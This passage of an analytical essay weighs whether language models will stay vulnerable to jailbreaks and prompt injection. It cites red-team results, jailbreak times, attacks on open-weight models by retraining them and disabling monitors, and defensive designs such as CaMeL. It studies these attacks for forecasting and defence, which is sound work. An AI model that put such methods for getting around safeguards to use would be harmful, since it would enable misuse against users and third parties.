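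A low attack success rate may also depend more on the attacks tested than on the model. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 research in which human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment that may help explain the gap. Researchers attacked a small model with two automated tools, then trained one copy on each tool's successful attacks.

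| Attack tool | Successful attacks used for training | Worst result against new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

The copy trained on more attacks did worse, and the same happened in three of the team's four comparisons. The researchers think this is because the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so thousands of successes amounted to far fewer independent cases. They then built a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new kinds of attack. Agents trained with it resisted standard attacks more than 99.5% of the time, but attackers who adapted over about 250 tries still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The team had chosen those tasks because they were easy to attack, so the rate would probably be lower on typical tasks.

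### How much work a jailbreak takes

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested. It measured an increase from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours in the expert work needed to break safeguards against biological misuse, but progress elsewhere was much more limited. Davies reported that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours. Models with published weights were much easier to break, because an attacker can retrain them to stop refusing and switch off any separate monitor.

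The 2026 results show no comparable jump for cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. According to the security vendor Penligent, the institute found universal jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release. FAR.AI had found none in GPT-5.6 Sol with the limited attacks used for its leaderboard, so the difference probably reflects how hard the testers tried.

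Hours of work are an imperfect measure of a model's safeguards because attackers improve too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that a method published that February made jailbreaks easier to find. A model that takes six hours to jailbreak with the new method could therefore have stronger safeguards than one that took seven hours without it. CNAS also reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks by agents within days. Anthropic stated in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both accounts can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on too narrow a range of harmful tasks to count as universal.

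Automated attacks give lower figures because no expert is involved. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian research institute AI4I, tested two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using four families of attack. The best attack succeeded on 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. Even the lower rate means hundreds of harmful answers, and the attacking model usually obtained them within one or two rounds of revision. AI4I concluded that sustained automated pressure could still reliably break the best models. That is right if one harmful answer counts as a break, but an attacker with one particular request would usually have failed.

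### Slow progress, or a closing gap

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando et al., 2026) points out that a decade of work on defending models against small changes to images produced only slow progress, often because researchers tested their defences badly. It argues that the problems with language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and warns that another decade of work may achieve little.

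Failures are harder to count in language models than in image models. An attack on an image model can change the image only by a fixed amount, and the image has a correct label, so anyone can count the failures. An attack on a language model can be any text, and people may disagree about whether the answer was harmful. A company can also change its safeguards between tests. Rando and colleagues doubt that measured attack rates are reliable, so the falling rates do not refute their argument.

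*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect jailbreaks by people to become rarer. The researchers had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, using methods that resemble human persuasion. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. Attacks usually succeeded when the attacker was more capable than its target, and the success rate fell quickly once the target was the more capable model.

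They measured capability as the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If *A* is the attacker's score and *T* the target's, the gap between them is

*δ* = ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)) − ln(*T*/(1 − *T*))

and the predicted success rate follows an S-shaped curve,

success = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* + *bδ*)))

where *a* and *b* depend on the target. For an attacker that scores 60% and a target that scores 80%, *δ* is about −1. With invented values of *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, the attack would succeed about 12% of the time, compared with 50% for an equally capable attacker. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human attacker would score about 90%, and forecast that people would become steadily less effective as models pass that level.

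This seems to conflict with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to human attackers. Both could be right if those attackers were still more capable than nearly all of the models, because the curve is fairly flat in that range. Alternatively, newer models may be both more capable and better trained to refuse, with the training accounting for much of their resistance. Panfilov and colleagues left each developer's safety training in place, so they could not fully separate its effect from that of capability. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability predicted, which suggests that training affects resistance independently of capability.

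Even if the forecast is correct, it applies only to attackers whose ability stays fixed. Attackers can also use models, and Panfilov and colleagues found that better models are better attackers. If attackers' models improve as fast as the targets, the gap between them stays the same and the success rate may not fall. The study also didn't test prompt injection or attacks that use a model's weights. It supports a forecast that unaided people will find it harder to produce jailbreaks, but gives little reason to expect models that nobody can jailbreak.

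### Designs that limit what outside text can do

Developers can protect an agent from prompt injection without making its model immune. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software, which does not depend on the model's judgement. One simple rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could, so it could not open the user's private files even if the email fooled it.

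Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a more flexible design called CaMeL in 2025. Suppose that a user asks an agent to pay today's electricity bill. The work then goes through four stages:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the bill, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the bill and extracts the two values.
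3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before paying, the software checks a security policy, such as a rule that money may go only to accounts the user has already approved.

This restores much of the separation that parameterised queries provide. The user's request determines the program, and the bill only fills in values. A malicious bill can't add a step that forwards the user's tax documents, because the program existed before any model read the bill. The protection holds even if the second model treats everything it reads as true, as long as the software and the policies are correct. But the bill can still contain a false amount, which a policy or the user would have to catch. If the user had asked for a summary of the bill, that could be wrong too.

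The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL works badly when the agent can't know the steps in advance, as when a user asks it to read a list of chores and do them all. Someone also has to write the policies. If they are too strict, the agent will keep asking for permission, and users may start approving requests without reading them.

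Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described several other designs in 2025. In the strictest, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so outside text can't reach it, but the agent can do little beyond triggering those actions. A browser agent like Atlas is at the other extreme, since its usefulness comes from reading unfamiliar pages and deciding what to do next. For Atlas, OpenAI recommends weaker precautions that reduce the risk without guaranteeing safety, such as staying logged out of websites when possible, giving the agent specific instructions, and checking carefully before confirming a purchase or an email.

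None of these designs prevents jailbreaks, because they protect the user's instructions from outsiders, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Developers instead rely on training and on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for harmful requests and answers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government treated a single jailbreak as grounds for restricting a model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June and given Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude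 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new capability.

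Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably not yet possible for any developer. It said that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the UK AI Security Institute's record supports it. A rule that suspends any model with a known jailbreak would also favour models that nobody had examined. It is unclear whether the government was applying such a rule. Anthropic said the order didn't explain the security concern in detail, so officials may only have wanted time to investigate one report.

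The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the decision. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

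Access returned even though the safeguards were still imperfect. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it expected people to find other jailbreaks. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Such errors are hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, about 99% of the requests it blocks will be harmless. Raising the catch rate further usually means blocking even more harmless requests.

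Anthropic proposed judging jailbreaks by their severity instead, and began drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft's criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first two. A government could use such a scale to restrict a model only when a jailbreak is serious. Outside testers would need to check companies' scores, though, because companies have a reason to rate jailbreaks of their own models as minor.

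Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is a much weaker claim than that no jailbreak exists. The model's classifiers wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but Anthropic deliberately kept them broad enough to block some harmless work because the new model was better at cyberattacks.

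## Weighing an architectural argument against a track record

Two kinds of evidence can inform a forecast of whether AI models will remain vulnerable to jailbreaks and prompt injection. The track record is the history of attempts to remove the weakness and their results. An architectural argument tries to show that the weakness follows from the systems' design, regardless of how past attempts to fix it turned out. Examples of both from cryptography, software and older kinds of machine learning give some idea of how far to trust each.

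### Ten runs of failure compared

| Class of systems | What counted as failure | Did researchers know the cause? | How varied were the attempts? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack ciphers | An attacker can read messages | Yes, disguises leaked the easy list | Low, mostly new disguises | Attackers broke most of them. Lattice encryption, a wider class, stands |
| Obfuscators built on multilinear maps | An attacker learns what the program should hide | Yes, the zero test leaked secrets | Low, four maps with the same kind of test | A sound scheme came in 2020 but is too slow to use |
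| Conventional C compilers | A valid program gets a wrong translation | Yes, people judged without proof when optimisations were safe | High in code, low in method | CompCert's proofs removed the optimisation bugs |
| Large C programs | An attacker can exploit a memory error | Yes, one unchecked access is enough | Many teams, one language | Rare in memory-safe languages, still common in C |
| Perceptrons of limited order | The machine can't compute parity | Yes, a theorem explained it | Up to a hundred groups, similar machines | Multilayer networks got past the limit |
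| Transformers on reasoning tasks | Low scores on multiplication, planning and puzzles | Partly, training mattered a great deal | Low until 2024, mostly larger models | Most of these scores rose sharply |
| Image classifiers | A tiny change alters the label | Disputed | Thousands of papers, but many defences shared a flaw | The best networks are much harder to fool |
| Go programs | A weak opponent wins most games | Partly, large loops are rare in training | Three defences, two kinds of network | New adversaries beat every defence |
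| Language models: prompt injection | The model obeys outside text | Partly, models confuse who is speaking | Training, detectors, restricted agents | Lower rates, and some designs limit the damage |
| Language models: jailbreaks | The model helps with a harmful request | Disputed | Training and classifiers | The best-defended models take experts longer to break |

In the first five rows, researchers knew why the systems failed, and a design without that cause eventually worked. In the last four, they disagree about the cause or know only part of it, and the failures continue. This pattern is partly hindsight, because people become sure of an explanation once someone has used it to build something that works. Knowing the cause also isn't enough to produce a working design. By 2016 obfuscation researchers knew that the zero test leaked secrets but didn't yet know how to build obfuscation without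 it.

We can't infer from the table that about half of all runs of failure end, because people tend to write histories of the runs that ended in a surprise. Attempts to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, ended differently. They failed for more than two thousand years before Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that the construction is impossible. The unresolved cases are also younger. C programs had exploitable memory errors for decades before safer languages began to displace C, whereas people have been jailbreaking chatbots for only about four years.

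### How runs of failure ended

Engineers most often kept the goal and changed the design to remove the cause of the failures. CompCert's developers replaced human judgement with proofs, Rust's designers moved memory checks from the programmer to the compiler, and multilayer networks learned features that perceptrons' designers had to supply.

Obfuscation researchers also lowered their goal. The 2001 theorem ruled out a perfect black box, but a weaker guarantee turned out to be useful and probably achievable. Designers of everyday encryption had done the same, giving up Shannon's perfect secrecy for ciphers that an attacker could break in principle but not with a realistic amount of computing. A weaker guarantee helps only if it is still strong enough for its intended use. Randomized smoothing protects image classifiers only against changes smaller than those the usual tests allow, so it hasn't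 ended that run of failures.

Lattice encryption and the 2020 obfuscator rest on assumptions that nobody has proved but many experts have tried to refute. Defences for language models rest on no comparable assumptions. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) see little hope of principled defences while nobody can formally define a harmful answer or limit what an attacker may type. They argue this in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, an earlier version of their paper on slow progress.

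Developers can also leave the weak component alone and put the protection outside it. In an interview from early 2025, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini described an agent that uses a web browser. Ordinary software between the model and the browser could block all typing into password fields, whatever the model wrote. This would fail on a website whose custom password box the software didn't recognise.

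Carlini also described a run of failures that ended through persistence. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data, came after cryptographers had spent decades breaking ciphers of this kind and changing whatever each attack exploited. They can prove that AES resists certain known attacks, but not that it resists every attack. Machine learning might follow the same path, though Carlini thought it would be harder, because a cipher only has to resist attack while a model also has to be useful.

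The two fields' systems also break differently. AES with a 128-bit key should take about 2^128 steps to break. Cryptographers would call it broken if an attack needed only 2^127, which is still far beyond any computer, so they usually get a warning long before an attack becomes practical. Defences for language models tend to fail all at once. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports attacks on 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which used a variety of techniques. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A series of total breaks doesn't suggest that designers are getting close, as a series of partial breaks would.

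### Four tests for an architectural argument

An architectural argument can justify a forecast that the track record alone cannot, but only if the argument applies to the systems the forecast covers. Four questions help check whether it does.

An architectural argument supports a forecast only if its assumptions cover the systems in the forecast. Physics limits how small a vacuum tube can be, and Carlini (2025) notes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that nobody could have built a computer with a million tubes per square inch. That limit was real, but it didn't hold for computers in general, because engineers switched to transistors. Similarly, the theorem about what a transformer can compute covers only a single pass through the network, so it doesn't apply to models that write out their reasoning.

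**Does the argument prove that failures exist, or that they are common or easy to cause?** The diagonal argument about hallucination proves only that failures exist, so it can't support a forecast that hallucination will stay common.

One test of an architectural argument is whether its mechanism predicts the failures already seen. The idea that convolution alone made Go programs misjudge loops failed this test, because a transformer misjudged them too. Some claims are too vague to fail it. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Carlini complains that people say "AIs can never reason" instead of making a claim that could be refuted, such as that no AI will beat a human at Go. He later urged people who believe in a fundamental limit to write down in advance what would change their minds. Around 2021, he himself held that a model trained to predict the next token could not stay coherent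 for more than a few paragraphs, but models soon did.

**Is there a counterexample?** The seL4 kernel is written in C and has been proved free of memory errors, which refutes the claim that all C programs must have them. A counterexample has to belong to the class the claim covers and face the same kind of attack. Human vision doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody can run a white-box attack on a brain.

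The single-stream argument about prompt injection does fairly well on these tests. It covers any model in which outside text can influence every later token, which includes most proposed alternatives to the transformer. It doesn't cover software around the model, and it has little bearing on jailbreaks. It shows that attacks are possible but not how often they will work, and measured success rates have fallen sharply between recent models. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion supports the mechanism, and no language model is yet a clear counterexample. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that the next few models will sometimes be fooled, but less reason to expect that fooling them will always be easy.

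### Inside and outside views

Forecasters take the inside view when they reason from how a particular system works, and the outside view when they reason from how similar cases turned out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the distinction with Amos Tversky, illustrated it with a textbook he was helping to write. Judging by its own progress, the team expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team ended up taking eight years to finish the book.

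The best argument for the outside view is that people close to a problem nearly always have a reason to think that this attempt is different. In 2024 davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, predicted that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of the year. His prediction drew on a new method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks commented on a prediction market about the claim, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, that three models based partly on this method were still unbroken in a competition with about 500 entrants. Another user replied that such models also refused to explain how to grow roses. By December the market probability was 4%, and Rando and colleagues cite later work that got around methods of this kind. A forecast based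 only on the failure of earlier defences would have been more accurate than davidad's.

The best argument for the inside view is that a track record is a guide only while its causes stay the same, and the record doesn't show when they change. Carlini's example is the US space programme. NASA put a person in space within three years of its founding in 1958 and people on the Moon by 1969, so an observer at the time might have expected a lunar base soon after. But NASA's share of the federal budget had grown about fortyfold in seven years, and then fell by half. An observer who asked what was driving the progress would have had reason to doubt it would continue.

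The outside view also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases counted as similar. A language model's vulnerability to attack belongs to several reference classes with different track records.

| Reference class | Record | Forecast it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Things people said language models could never do | Models soon did many of them | The weakness will disappear within a few years |
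| Defences of machine-learning models against adaptive attacks | Attackers broke nearly all of them | The weakness will persist |
| Ciphers with short, reusable keys | Strong ones emerged after decades of breaks | The weakness will disappear, but slowly |
| Large software products | Flaws remain, but the best products take great skill to exploit | Attacks will become expensive but not impossible |

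Models have an impressive record of overcoming failures on reasoning tasks. In March 2025 Carlini offered to write a paper with anyone who could name tasks that people find trivial and no model would soon solve, and guessed there was a 70% chance that the models would win. Those tasks stayed the same while the models improved, but an attacker can look for a new attack after every improvement. Rando and colleagues similarly distinguish average-case from worst-case security. Newer models may fail less often on typical attacks, yet most could still produce harmful answers under a determined one. The record of defences is therefore more relevant to forecasts about security than the record on reasoning tasks.

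Choosing a reference class therefore takes some inside-view reasoning about what causes the failures. Carlini combined the two views when he assessed TAR, a defence meant to stop people from retraining a model to be harmful. As soon as he read the paper, he expected TAR to break, because its designers had trained it against weak, one-step attacks, just as the first users of adversarial training had done with image classifiers. The earlier failures were good evidence about TAR because it shared their cause, and an attack that took many steps did break it.

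The record of failed defences also has another possible explanation. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) largely attributes the lack of progress to weak evaluation and improvised defences. If that is right, the record is weaker evidence about what is possible for language models than its length suggests. It is still a good basis for predicting how the next defence will perform, unless researchers change how they test their work.

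### Carlini's question about open-weight models

In November 2024 Carlini asked readers about 30 questions on the future of AI. One was whether a leading open-weight AI system, whose weights anyone can download, would reliably withstand jailbreaks and prompt injection. To qualify, the model must have been available for a while, people must agree that it is hard to break, and no research papers may show how to break it. It doesn't have to be perfect. Carlini gave Linux, Chrome, Word and PDF viewers as examples of software that reliably withstands attacks.

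Someone copied the question to Manifold, where people bet play money on forecasts, under the title *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*. In September 2025 the market gave these probabilities.

| Deadline | Market probability |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 22% |
| 1 January 2027 | 51% |
| 1 January 2028 | 57% |
| 1 January 2029 | 76% |
| 1 January 2030 | 83% |

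These figures deserve little weight. The market had seven traders and 116 units of play money, about a ninth of what Manifold offered each new user, so one person could have set most of the prices.

Carlini was much less hopeful, though he gave no number for this question. Carlini (2025) described his readers' answers as pessimistic about progress on "these kinds of hard problems" and said he tended to agree. In the *Cognitive Revolution* interview, he said his median prediction was perhaps that models would stay roughly as vulnerable as they were. He still had some hope of a new idea within a couple of years, partly because other areas of AI had advanced faster than he expected, but he was "not optimistic".

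The first deadline passed without a model that qualified. In November 2025, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reported pervasive vulnerabilities in all eight open-weight models tested. The second deadline is less than four weeks away, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, is far from meeting the standard. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly but up to 99.4% under attack.

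Even someone who trusted the market should now lower its final figure. It gave a 49% chance that no model would qualify by January 2027, and a 32% chance that the first would qualify in the three years after that. Since none has qualified, the chance that one will by January 2030 is 32/49, or about 65%. That calculation still relies on the market's other assumptions, which look doubtful after its forecast for 2026 turned out so badly.

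Some of these failures reflect a lack of effort more than a limit of the architecture. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, released earlier in 2026, helped British and American government testers with offensive cyber work without pushback. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had mixed safeguards but may have been more robust to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models NIST had evaluated. Developers of open-weight models could probably do much better with existing methods.

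### Why jailbreaks and prompt injection need different fixes

Carlini's question requires one system to resist both attacks, and the promising defences for open-weight models each help with only one.

For jailbreaks, the person running the model may be the attacker. Rando and colleagues point out that nobody can stop people from editing weights they have downloaded, so what matters is whether the edits achieve anything useful. One response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena* describes an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues did this by filtering the training data. The model kept its general abilities and became much less vulnerable to retraining meant to elicit harmful knowledge. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* therefore goes too far in stating that there is no evidence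 that new training approaches will resist such attacks.

Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related data from the model's training but keeping its general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Struppek and colleagues still got harmful answers in every area they tested, including cyberattacks. The model's compliance rate doesn't show how useful those answers were, so the filtering may still have reduced the danger.

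Carlini gave a reason to doubt that filtering training data will be enough for more capable models. A model trained without any biology might still learn it from textbooks a user pastes into the prompt. Google's Gemini had already answered exercises in a language with very few speakers after reading a book about it. A developer who filters the data wants a model that learns quickly from what it reads, except about certain subjects.

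Filtering does almost nothing against prompt injection, which uses ordinary abilities, such as sending email, to harm the user. But the likely victim is the person running the model, who wants to keep protections on. Software that restricts an agent can therefore work as well with an open-weight model as with a closed one.

### Working the forecast through

Let *s* be the probability that the architectural argument is sound, in the strong sense that no model of the current kind can reliably withstand these attacks. Let *a* be the chance that a system qualifies by the deadline if the argument is sound, and *b* the chance if it isn't. Then

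P(a system qualifies) = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

For Carlini's question with a deadline of January 2030, *a* should be slightly above zero, because someone might build a new kind of model in time. A value of 1% seems reasonable.

If the argument is unsound, three things still have to happen. Researchers have to find a defence that works, probably by the end of 2028, since the model must have been available for a while. The developer of a leading open-weight model has to use it. The model then has to survive about a year of serious attacks. Rough estimates of 40%, 50% and 50% give *b* = 10%. The 40% allows for AI systems doing more of the research, but it isn't higher because a defence is harder to check than a mathematical proof and better AI also helps attackers. Even if researchers were 80% likely to find a defence in time, *b* would be only 20%.

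The next table varies the question. Its values for *a* and *b* are judgements, not measurements.

| What has to happen | *a* | *b* | *s* = 20% | *s* = 50% | *s* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, no published attack of any kind, by 2030 | 0% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Open-weight model about as hard to break as Chrome, even for attackers who retrain it, by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
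| The same, but attackers can only supply text, by 2030 | 1% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| The same, but by 2035 | 5% | 40% | 33% | 23% | 12% |
| Closed product with monitors and restricted agents that takes experts weeks to break, by 2030 | 50% | 70% | 66% | 60% | 54% |

The third row seems closest to what Carlini meant. The single-stream argument passes some of the four tests but is not a proof, so 40% is a reasonable value for *s*, which gives about 6%. Giving the updated market figure of 65% a tenth of the weight would raise this to about 12%.

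The threshold matters because Carlini's criteria conflict. Researchers regularly publish attacks on Chrome and Linux, so requiring that no such papers exist would disqualify the software Carlini named as the standard. A lack of papers could also mean that nobody had tried very hard to find attacks. Google can fix a flaw in Chrome for nearly everyone with an update, whereas a jailbreaker can keep using an old copy of an open-weight model.

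The class makes the largest difference. Monitors and restricted agents can protect a closed product even if the model inside it can always be fooled, so the last row stays above 50% even when the architectural argument is probably sound. That row also has a lower threshold (weeks of expert work), which the best products may already be approaching.

The architectural argument matters more for longer-range forecasts. For the question closest to Carlini's, raising *s* from 20% to 80% lowers the forecast for 2035 by 21 percentage points but the forecast for 2030 by only about 5, because success by 2030 is unlikely either way. The dispute over whether the weakness is intrinsic therefore matters little to someone deciding whether to rely on an open-weight model in the next three years, but it is important in deciding whether to fund a decade of research on removing the weakness.
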